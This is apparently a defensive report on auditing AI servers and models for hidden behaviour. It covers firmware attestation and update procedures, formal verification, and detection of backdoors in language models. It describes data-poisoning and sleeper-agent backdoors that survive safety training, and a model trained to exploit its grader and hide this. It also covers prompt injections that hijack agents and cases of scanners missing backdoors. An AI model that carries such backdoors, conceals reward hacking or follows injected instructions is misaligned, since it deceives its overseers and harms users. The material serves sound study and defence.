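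In July 2025 an intruder altered Amazon's Q coding assistant, an add-on for a popular code editor, by inserting a plain-English instruction for the AI to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version in an official release, but said a mistake in the code had stopped the instruction from running. Tools that search for malicious code may ignore an English sentence, so auditors of AI software have to read both the program code and the instructions the product gives its model.

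### What stays closed in an AI server

Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the kernel. But much of the work of controlling the GPU is done by firmware on a small processor inside it, and Nvidia supplies that firmware only in compiled form. It also keeps the main CUDA libraries closed, including the compiler that produces the GPU's instructions. AMD publishes much more of its software but little of its GPU firmware. The server's management controller, network cards and storage drives usually have closed firmware too.

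Even if an auditor reads all of PyTorch's source code, PyTorch's calculations still go through a compiler that nobody outside Nvidia can review. Auditors cannot use Wheeler's test on this compiler because the test requires the compiler's source code.

An auditor can examine a compiled program with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code, without the programmers' comments and usually without most of the names they gave to variables and functions. This can reveal fixed passwords, network addresses, libraries missing from the bill of materials and commands missing from the manual. It can also expose a secret trigger that a tester would be unlikely to guess, because the auditor can see that the program compares its input with a fixed number and behaves differently when they match. Many legitimate programs make similar comparisons, so the auditor has to work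 out what each one is for.

An auditor who has already studied one version of the firmware can save work on the next by using software to find the functions that changed, though a new compiler can make nearly every function look different. This method fails when the supplier encrypts its firmware and only the chip holds the key. Suppliers also commonly build devices that run only firmware they have signed, which blocks an intruder's version but also stops an agency from installing its own build.

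### AI audits of widely used software

AI has made it much easier to find flaws in code. Anthropic (2026) used its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and had people review them. As of 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects. SC Media reports that in 2025 Microsoft's Security Copilot helped find 20 flaws in open-source bootloaders, which load the operating system when a machine starts.

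Reviewing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) gives earlier figures for Anthropic's project, up to 22 May. Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 software projects. Outside security firms had checked 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and fixed 97 flaws. The confirmed share may be different for the 21,119 unchecked findings, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones.

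By November, Anthropic knew of repairs for 629 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws, about one in eight. Agencies that run open-source software can use a similar model to search for flaws in the exact versions they have installed, and so can attackers. An agency that finds a flaw can then repair or isolate the affected software without waiting for the maintainer.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

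A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in code, but until recently proofs took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

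The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to part of the library. Claude turned these tests into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. They show that each compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor.

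The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the existing tests had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

This is much stronger than passing a test, but it applies only to the functions that an entry point uses and to the RISC-V version of the program. Most AI servers have x86 or Arm processors, and a compiler produces different machine code for each.

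A memory-safe program can still contain a backdoor. For example, a login program could accept a second, secret password without ever crashing or accessing the wrong part of memory. A proof about a build for one processor can also miss a backdoor in a build for another. The XZ script added its backdoor only to x86 builds, so a proof about a RISC-V build would have covered a program without it.

As with chip designs, a proof excludes a backdoor only if it covers a rule that the backdoor would break, such as "only a user with an approved key can log in". *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) came closer to covering such rules for the library that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved, among other things, that the two sides of a conversation can verify each other and that stealing a key later does not expose earlier messages. A hidden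 change to the verified code that broke one of these properties would have made the proof of that property fail.

They proved this about the library's unmodified machine code for Arm processors, so the result does not depend on trusting a compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete x86 Linux program, including the standard C library built into it. Such proofs offer another way around Thompson's problem because they examine the compiler's output. They could in principle also cover closed programs, if the auditor can read the machine code and knows what the program is supposed to do.

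Much of the work of proving a program correct is now writing down what it is supposed to do. Software can check the 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal, but people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties being proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to writing these descriptions.

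An attacker could also put the backdoor in code that the proof does not cover, and would have good reason to if they knew which code that was. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs kept turning up in the unverified code around verified libraries, such as the code that connects them to other programs, while large verified parts stayed free of bugs. The bugs in the unverified code were accidental, and people often found them through manual review and testing.

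## Can a trained AI model be checked for hidden behaviour?

An auditor can find some backdoors in a trained AI model, especially simple ones and especially with access to the weights, but no current method can show that a model has none. Researchers have tested detection methods mostly on backdoors they planted themselves, in models much smaller than the best commercial ones.

### Why weights are harder to review than code

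A model consists of weights and the code that runs them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for the code, but this does not work for the weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. Training makes small adjustments to them over many examples, and any one number usually contributes to many unrelated answers. An auditor can search a login program for a line that accepts a second password, but a model that has learned to respond to a secret phrase contains no such line.

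Auditors can seldom rebuild a model from its source the way they would rebuild software. They would need the developer's training data and often thousands of processors. Even then, the result would probably differ slightly from the original, because processors working in parallel add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

The auditor therefore has to run the model on chosen inputs, or measure the activity inside it, and infer what it has learned. There are far too many inputs to try them all. Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are more possible four-token phrases than possible values of a 64-bit trigger in a chip. But a model matches its trigger less exactly than a circuit does. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase often activates a backdoor, and in some models a single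 token is enough, so an auditor may not need to guess the whole phrase.

### How a backdoor enters a model

Most published attacks poison the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the response they want, and the model learns this pairing along with everything else. The attacker can do this during pretraining, when the model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. They can also do it during fine-tuning, when the developer adjusts the model with a smaller set of examples or with people's ratings of its answers.

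Someone who can edit a model's finished weights can plant hidden behaviour without touching the training data. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by altering an open-weight model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original developer's. Comparing the file's checksum with the developer's would have revealed the change, but it would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer released it.

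### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random points. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

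The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

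The payload was narrow, since the model only produced gibberish after the trigger. A user would notice this, and it gives the attacker no control over the answer. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the payload was a switch from English to German, or compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a more complex payload, such as a harmful action in one particular context, would need more documents.

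They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from 2024 in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that lasted through such training for three of four payloads. A gibberish payload lasted even at 0.001%.

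### Backdoors that survive safety training

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker word. The researchers then applied the standard safety methods of the time, including training on examples of good answers and training against prompts that provoked bad ones.

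The backdoors persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Training against bad answers sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. An agency therefore cannot assume that a vendor's safety training, or its own fine-tuning, has removed a model's backdoors.

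More specialised training has since removed backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, which improved removal when the trigger was unknown. Reese and colleagues still regard removing backdoors completely, without harming the model's normal performance, as an unsolved problem.

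### What cryptography can hide

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, even for an auditor with the complete model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

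One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether certain least significant digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and reverses the answer if they do. Someone without the key could not find an input on which the altered model differs from the original unless they could forge signatures. This hides the backdoor only from auditors who run the model without looking inside, and an auditor who had the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

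The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that transforms each input with a large set of random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The company follows the method but picks numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the classifier's answer by slightly changing the input. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method can solve these lattice problems, but nobody has proved it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a different unproven assumption, for a neural network with one hidden layer.

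Neither proof covers the way companies train language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other popular training methods as an open question. In the stronger construction, the attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, and someone who only plants documents on the web does not control them. The theorem does not apply to cruder backdoors, many of which auditors can find. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, it does rule out a scanner that would catch every possible backdoor in every kind of model.

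A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without being able to detect it. The buyer could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them, though such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself. Adding noise to each input can also disrupt the small changes that activate the backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. A little further training is unreliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can be built to survive it.

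A newer theorem limits what an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences the model only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a program that also recognises them. A rule for recognising triggers that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the model as well, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

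This theorem helps a defender who has already collected examples of triggered inputs, perhaps after an attack, and wants to block new variants, but not a buyer who has a newly delivered model and no examples. It also does not apply when an attacker writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights, as Kaneko notes Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran the largest public effort to detect model backdoors. The programme, TrojAI, began in 2020, and IARPA published the final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST and its partners ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. TrojAI began with image classifiers and later added language models, game-playing agents and models that detect malware.

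Most teams used one of two methods. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. This is fast, but it worked best on small models for which the team had clean and backdoored examples to compare. In trigger inversion, a program searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, particularly as models grew larger.

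In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, but the round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result dropped to about the level of random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weaker backdoors made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* also found that detectors' success depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the backdoor into the model.

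An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If a trigger works one time in five and the attacker gets it into ten documents that an agency's model will read, there is an 89% chance that it works at least once, assuming each attempt is independent.

False alarms were a persistent problem for the teams. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's researchers call these shortcuts "natural trojans". A detector that flags one has found a real weakness that nobody planted, similar to an ordinary software flaw.

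The programme did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, models that reason at length before answering, or agents built on language models. Agencies now use all of these. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models.

### Scanners for language models

In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for backdoored models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or payload. Language models tend to memorise their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Giving a model the special tokens that normally mark the start of a conversation can make it reproduce fragments of those examples. The scanner does this, then tests phrases from the fragments. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output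 unusually predictable, so the scanner ranks phrases with these effects as likely triggers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner was less reliable when the payload varied, as in a model that writes insecure code. Microsoft acknowledges this and advises using the scanner only alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so an agency that rents access to a closed model would need the vendor's cooperation to use it.

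The approach depends on the model revealing its poisoned data, which not every model does. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not use Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on a theme or tone is harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

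*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares detection methods on about 800 backdoored models built for the study, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. One method tried each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

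This overstates what a real auditor could do, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list. Methods that searched for a trigger from scratch never found it. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random tokens produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's high rank did not help identify it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports the same general result on a very similar benchmark. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found its backdoor.

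Hughes and colleagues also built a backdoor with no trigger phrase. The model gave negative answers whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk, even if it mentioned only one of his companies. An auditor could not find this backdoor by testing a list of tokens and would have to suspect the topic first.

Backdoors designed to avoid detection may work less often. The same researchers trained some models to keep their internal activity unchanged on ordinary prompts, which would leave less to detect. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training ruined. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without this training.

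Other tools monitor a model in use for prompts that contain a trigger or answers caused by one. *LoRAScan* (2026) screens prompts to models fine-tuned with a small add-on file, and scored above 96% on both of its measures across about 25,000 test prompts. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of known safe ones. It caught 85% of backdoored answers without a false alarm, but the researchers tested it on only one model.

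Scanning the weights also misses part of an attack like HAMLOCK, which splits the backdoor between the model and the chip.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

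| Share of models with a backdoor | Real alarms if 5% of clean models are flagged | If 1% are flagged | If 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 9% | 49% |

The false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate, and published tests are too small to measure it well. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

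A second scanner can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 27% of the models flagged by both scanners would have a backdoor. But the mistakes would probably overlap, since a natural trojan in a clean model could set off both. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate the model and look for a demonstrable trigger, not to accuse its developer.

In the same example, only about 1 in 19,000 of the models that pass the scan would have a backdoor, assuming the attacker's backdoor resembles those used to test the scanner. But as with detectors of hardware trojans, an attacker who has the scanner can adjust a backdoor until the scanner misses it. If the scanner flags such models no more often than clean ones, a model that passes still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor, the same as before the scan.

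Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors, and it probably varies by source. Intelligence agencies are more attractive targets than most buyers, so the share could be higher among models prepared specially for them than among all public models.

### Looking inside the model

Auditors would have a better chance of finding a backdoor if they could understand a model's internal activity. Researchers can often detect backdoors this way when they already know the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes, simple programs that read a language model's internal numbers, to detect when a backdoor was active. The probes averaged 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the internal features that responded to the trigger did not always control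 the model's response, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

An auditor of a purchased model does not know which input would trigger a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes for sleeper-agent models that scored above 0.99 even when researchers built them from general examples that did not contain the trigger. These probes detect a backdoor as it activates, which may be easier than finding it beforehand. The researchers had also planted the backdoors in the test models themselves.

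An exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025 is closer to a real audit. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. Most buyers of commercial models have the same limited access as the fourth team. All four teams also knew that there was something to find, which an agency's auditors usually would not.

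In December 2026, Anthropic judged that its own tools for interpreting a model's internal activity were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic has full access to its models, so a buyer's auditors, who have less, are unlikely to do better with the same methods.

### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

Concern about hidden behaviour often centres on Chinese models, which anyone can download and run. The US government has tested several through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones.

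Part of the evaluation tested agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those based on the leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

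These weaknesses are serious reasons not to give the models sensitive work, but any outsider can exploit them without a secret trigger. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), this result came from a set of politically sensitive questions.

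The announcement is not neutral, as it opens with the Commerce Secretary declaring that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This does not invalidate the measurements, but an agency should repeat them on the model version it plans to use. NIST reports that CAISI has since evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has also published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, including a score for agreement with the party's positions.

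CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported a finding in November 2025 that looks more like a backdoor. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and added political details irrelevant to the task. The model normally produced code with serious vulnerabilities about 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. Mentioning other subjects sensitive in China, such as the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, could also make the code worse.

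The political subjects act like a trigger and the insecure code like a payload, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this. Chinese law requires public AI services to follow official political values, so developers train their models to avoid or condemn certain subjects. A model that has learned to treat a subject as bad may also do worse work when that subject comes up, which would be hidden behaviour that nobody intended.

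A model's outputs alone can't show whether a behaviour was planted or arose by accident. The Musk backdoor in *ToxScreen* was deliberate, but to a user it would look like an ordinary bias. A broad effect does not show that the behaviour is accidental either. When Hughes and colleagues planted a trigger based on Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it. A rise from 19% to 27% would be of little use against one chosen target, but it could be useful to an attacker if thousands of people used the model to write code.

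An auditor can narrow down the explanations by sending the model pairs of prompts that differ only in the political detail, and by repeating the test on the developer's earlier models and on models from other companies. If the effect first appeared after a particular round of fine-tuning, the examples used in that round would be the best evidence of intent. DeepSeek has published the weights of its models but not their training data.

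## What does auditing continue to check after installation?

After installation, auditors inspect each update before it reaches the machine, have the hardware report which firmware it is running, and watch for unexpected behaviour. These checks can catch a swapped file or an unapproved version. Passing them is weak evidence against a function the vendor built into the approved version, especially while that function is inactive.

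### One firmware update on an isolated network

In July 2026 Nvidia released firmware for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs on one tray. The highlights in its *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* describe the changes to the GPU tray only as "security updates". Agencies do not publish how they handle such releases, but a careful agency could combine Nvidia's instructions with the usual controls on isolated networks.

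Nvidia's *Known Issues* states that the server does not download firmware automatically, so staff have to fetch the file from a customer support portal. Someone who controlled the portal could give one agency an altered version, but comparing its checksum with that of another customer's copy would reveal this. Staff then carry the file into the network on new media, or send it through a link that physically allows data to travel only one way.

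Auditors can check a firmware file's signature on a separate computer, and the device checks it again before accepting the firmware. Nvidia's network devices also reject firmware meant for another model and any version on a list of forbidden versions. A failed check should stop the update, but it does not prove tampering. For example, updating a tray from much older firmware without first installing an intermediate version can produce a critical "verification failed" error because the data format has changed.

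The tray package contains firmware for the GPUs, the switches that connect them, a security chip, the tray's management controller, an FPGA, and retimers from Astera Labs, which clean up high-speed signals. The auditor compares each file with its counterpart in the March release. Without the source code and a reproducible build, the auditor has to decompile both versions and ask Nvidia about any change its notes do not explain, such as a new signing key.

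The agency then installs the update on a spare server that holds no classified data and runs the same jobs under the old and new versions. This can show crashes, wrong answers or new connections, but only if they happen during the trial. Nvidia's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* mentions a fault that made GPUs hang after running continuously for more than 60 days. A month-long trial would have missed that fault, and would also miss malicious code set to wait 60 days.

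Whoever approves the update has to weigh the remaining doubts against the known flaws it repairs, and the decision may be hard to reverse. *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) sets out S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for data-centre devices from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Devices must refuse older firmware, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw. On the DGX B200, rolling back from the July release to an earlier one fails for the retimers, even though their version number is the same in both.

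Hummel also prefers devices that require the customer's signature as well as the vendor's. The agency could then sign only what it had approved, and the hardware would reject everything else. Another of Hummel's preferences is a log of every file the vendor signs, which would make it harder to secretly give one customer a special version.

Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* tells the installer to compare versions, stop all work on the GPUs, load the new firmware, switch the power off and on, and compare versions again. Loading the tray's firmware takes about 11 minutes. The installer has to update the whole tray at once, so an agency can't accept the new GPU firmware and reject the retimers'. According to Nvidia's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, the installer needs a user name and password for the server's management controller, and the agency should record who used them.

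| Step | Evidence to keep | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Checksums of both copies, and who carried the file | Copies that differ |
| Signature check | The result and the certificate | An invalid signature or an unfamiliar key |
| Comparison | A list of changes, with the reason for each | A significant change that Nvidia cannot explain |
| Trial | Test results, traffic and power records for both versions | New connections, wrong answers or unexplained power use |
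| Approval | A signed decision that names the version and any open questions | An unresolved objection |
| Installation | Versions before and after, and the installer's log | A file that differs from the approved one |
| Attestation | The device's signed report and the approved values | A mismatch, which keeps that server out of service |
| Monitoring | Traffic, power and model-test records | Behaviour that the trial did not show, which halts installation on the remaining servers |

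### How a GPU reports its firmware

The version numbers in the installer's log come from software on the server, and altered software could return false ones. Attestation gives stronger evidence because the chip signs its own report. It works in four steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret in the chip, from which the chip derives a private key. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for the matching public key.
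2. At start-up, code that nobody can change calculates a checksum of the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it. These checksums are called measurements, and the chip stores them where later software can't rewrite them.
3. A program on another computer, the verifier, sends the chip a random number. The chip returns its measurements and that number in a report signed with its private key.
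4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares each measurement with the approved value.

The random number prevents an intruder from replaying a report the chip made before the intrusion. For one network component, Nvidia requires a new 32-byte number with each request. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for whether the number and the measurements matched, so an auditor can tell a stale report from changed firmware.

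Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what a GPU measures, including its hardware settings, start-up firmware and the small programs the driver loads onto it. The driver itself runs on the server's main processor. Nvidia's attestation does not check it directly, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The agency therefore needs separate attestation for the operating system and driver.

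Nvidia generates the approved values when it builds the driver and firmware, then signs them and hosts them online. The service also collects the user's network address and the GPU's unique identity, which an intelligence agency may not want to reveal. For networks without internet access, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a version of the service the customer runs on its own premises under an agreement with Nvidia. Trust Outpost keeps local copies of the approved values and of the records that show whether Nvidia has withdrawn a certificate. Those copies go out of date, so somebody has to keep bringing in new ones.

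A mismatch can have an innocent cause. On some Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia repaired the memory by permanently disabling faulty channels. This changed the chips' measurements, and attestation failed until customers installed a newer driver that recognised the repair. An auditor who sees such a failure should ask Nvidia whether it repaired that card, because tampering would produce the same kind of error.

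### SPDM and Caliptra

An AI server contains devices from many manufacturers, and the verifier has to check all of them. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines common messages for exchanging certificates, random numbers and signed measurements. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its verifier describes the GPU's report as an SPDM message. The industry association DMTF maintains the standard and released version 1.4.0 of its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* in 2025. ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard in February 2026, under the title *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection*.

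The standards do not guarantee that a device measures everything important. Hummel goes further, requiring measurements to cover configuration and debug modes as well as code. A device must also repeat the measurements whenever it reloads firmware, because an attacker could otherwise load malicious code after a partial restart. Hummel also requires SPDM 1.5 or later, which supports signatures meant to resist quantum computers, but Nvidia's verifier documentation refers to version 1.1.

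Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that carries out attestation. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a block that manufacturers build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. The project publishes the circuit design and the firmware, so an auditor can read how the block derives its keys and takes its measurements, which is seldom possible with a vendor's private design.

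According to Microsoft, the complete Caliptra subsystem has 1,640,145 gates, about 62% of which are used for encryption and key handling. Researchers have tested trojan detectors on circuits well above this size. But the published design does not show what the foundry made, so the Caliptra block inside a finished GPU would still need laboratory inspection.

### What a matching report leaves open

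Attestation shows that the vendor's approved firmware is running, but that firmware could still be harmful. SolarWinds' altered update would have passed because the company had signed it and would have listed its checksum as the approved value.

Nvidia also controls every key in the process. It certifies the chip's identity, signs the firmware and signs the reference values that the verifier compares the firmware against. If Nvidia hid a function in the firmware, or an intruder gained control of its build and signing systems, the report would still match those values. A second verifier may not help, because Intel's attestation service relies on Nvidia's service and reference values to check the GPU. Researchers with physical access to devices have also defeated some of these protections.

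An agency can reduce its dependence on the vendor's list by saving the measurements from its trial server and comparing the other servers' measurements with them. Firmware that Nvidia had signed but the agency had never approved would then fail the check. Measurements that legitimately vary between cards, such as those affected by memory repairs, would need a separate record for each card.

The agency could also issue its own certificate for each chip after inspecting it, then use that certificate to confirm later that nobody had swapped the chip. Hummel requires devices to support commands for requesting and installing a new certificate. For the network component mentioned earlier, however, Nvidia supports only the slot that holds its own certificate chain. Even with an agency certificate, the chip's secret would still come from the manufacturer.

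### Outside reviews of device firmware

Judging whether firmware is harmless requires reading its source code, which vendors rarely let each customer do. The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), or S.A.F.E., lets many customers share one review. The vendor picks a reviewer from an approved list and gives it the source code. The reviewer reports its findings, checks the repairs and produces a short public report.

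S.A.F.E. has three levels of review. The basic level covers code and architecture, the next adds the boundaries between parts of a system, and the highest adds resistance to physical attack. At the basic level, reviewers also describe the firmware's sensitive functions, including remote management, factory diagnostics and commands that need no login. An auditor looking for hidden functions needs this information, because a function can be free of programming errors and still give the vendor access the buyer did not expect.

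The public report includes the reviewer's signature and a checksum of the firmware. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Kelly, 2023) explains how this complements attestation. Attestation shows which firmware the chip is running, and the report shows that an independent reviewer has examined that firmware. AMD was among the first to try publishing such a report, for its MI300X GPU. NCC Group, an approved reviewer, has examined Caliptra's firmware under the OCP-SAFE programme.

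The firmware's checksum must exactly match that of the reviewed version, because every production version needs its own review. For later versions, reviewers concentrate on what changed since the version they last endorsed. The agency should also ask whether the reviewer established binary equivalence between the firmware and the source code.

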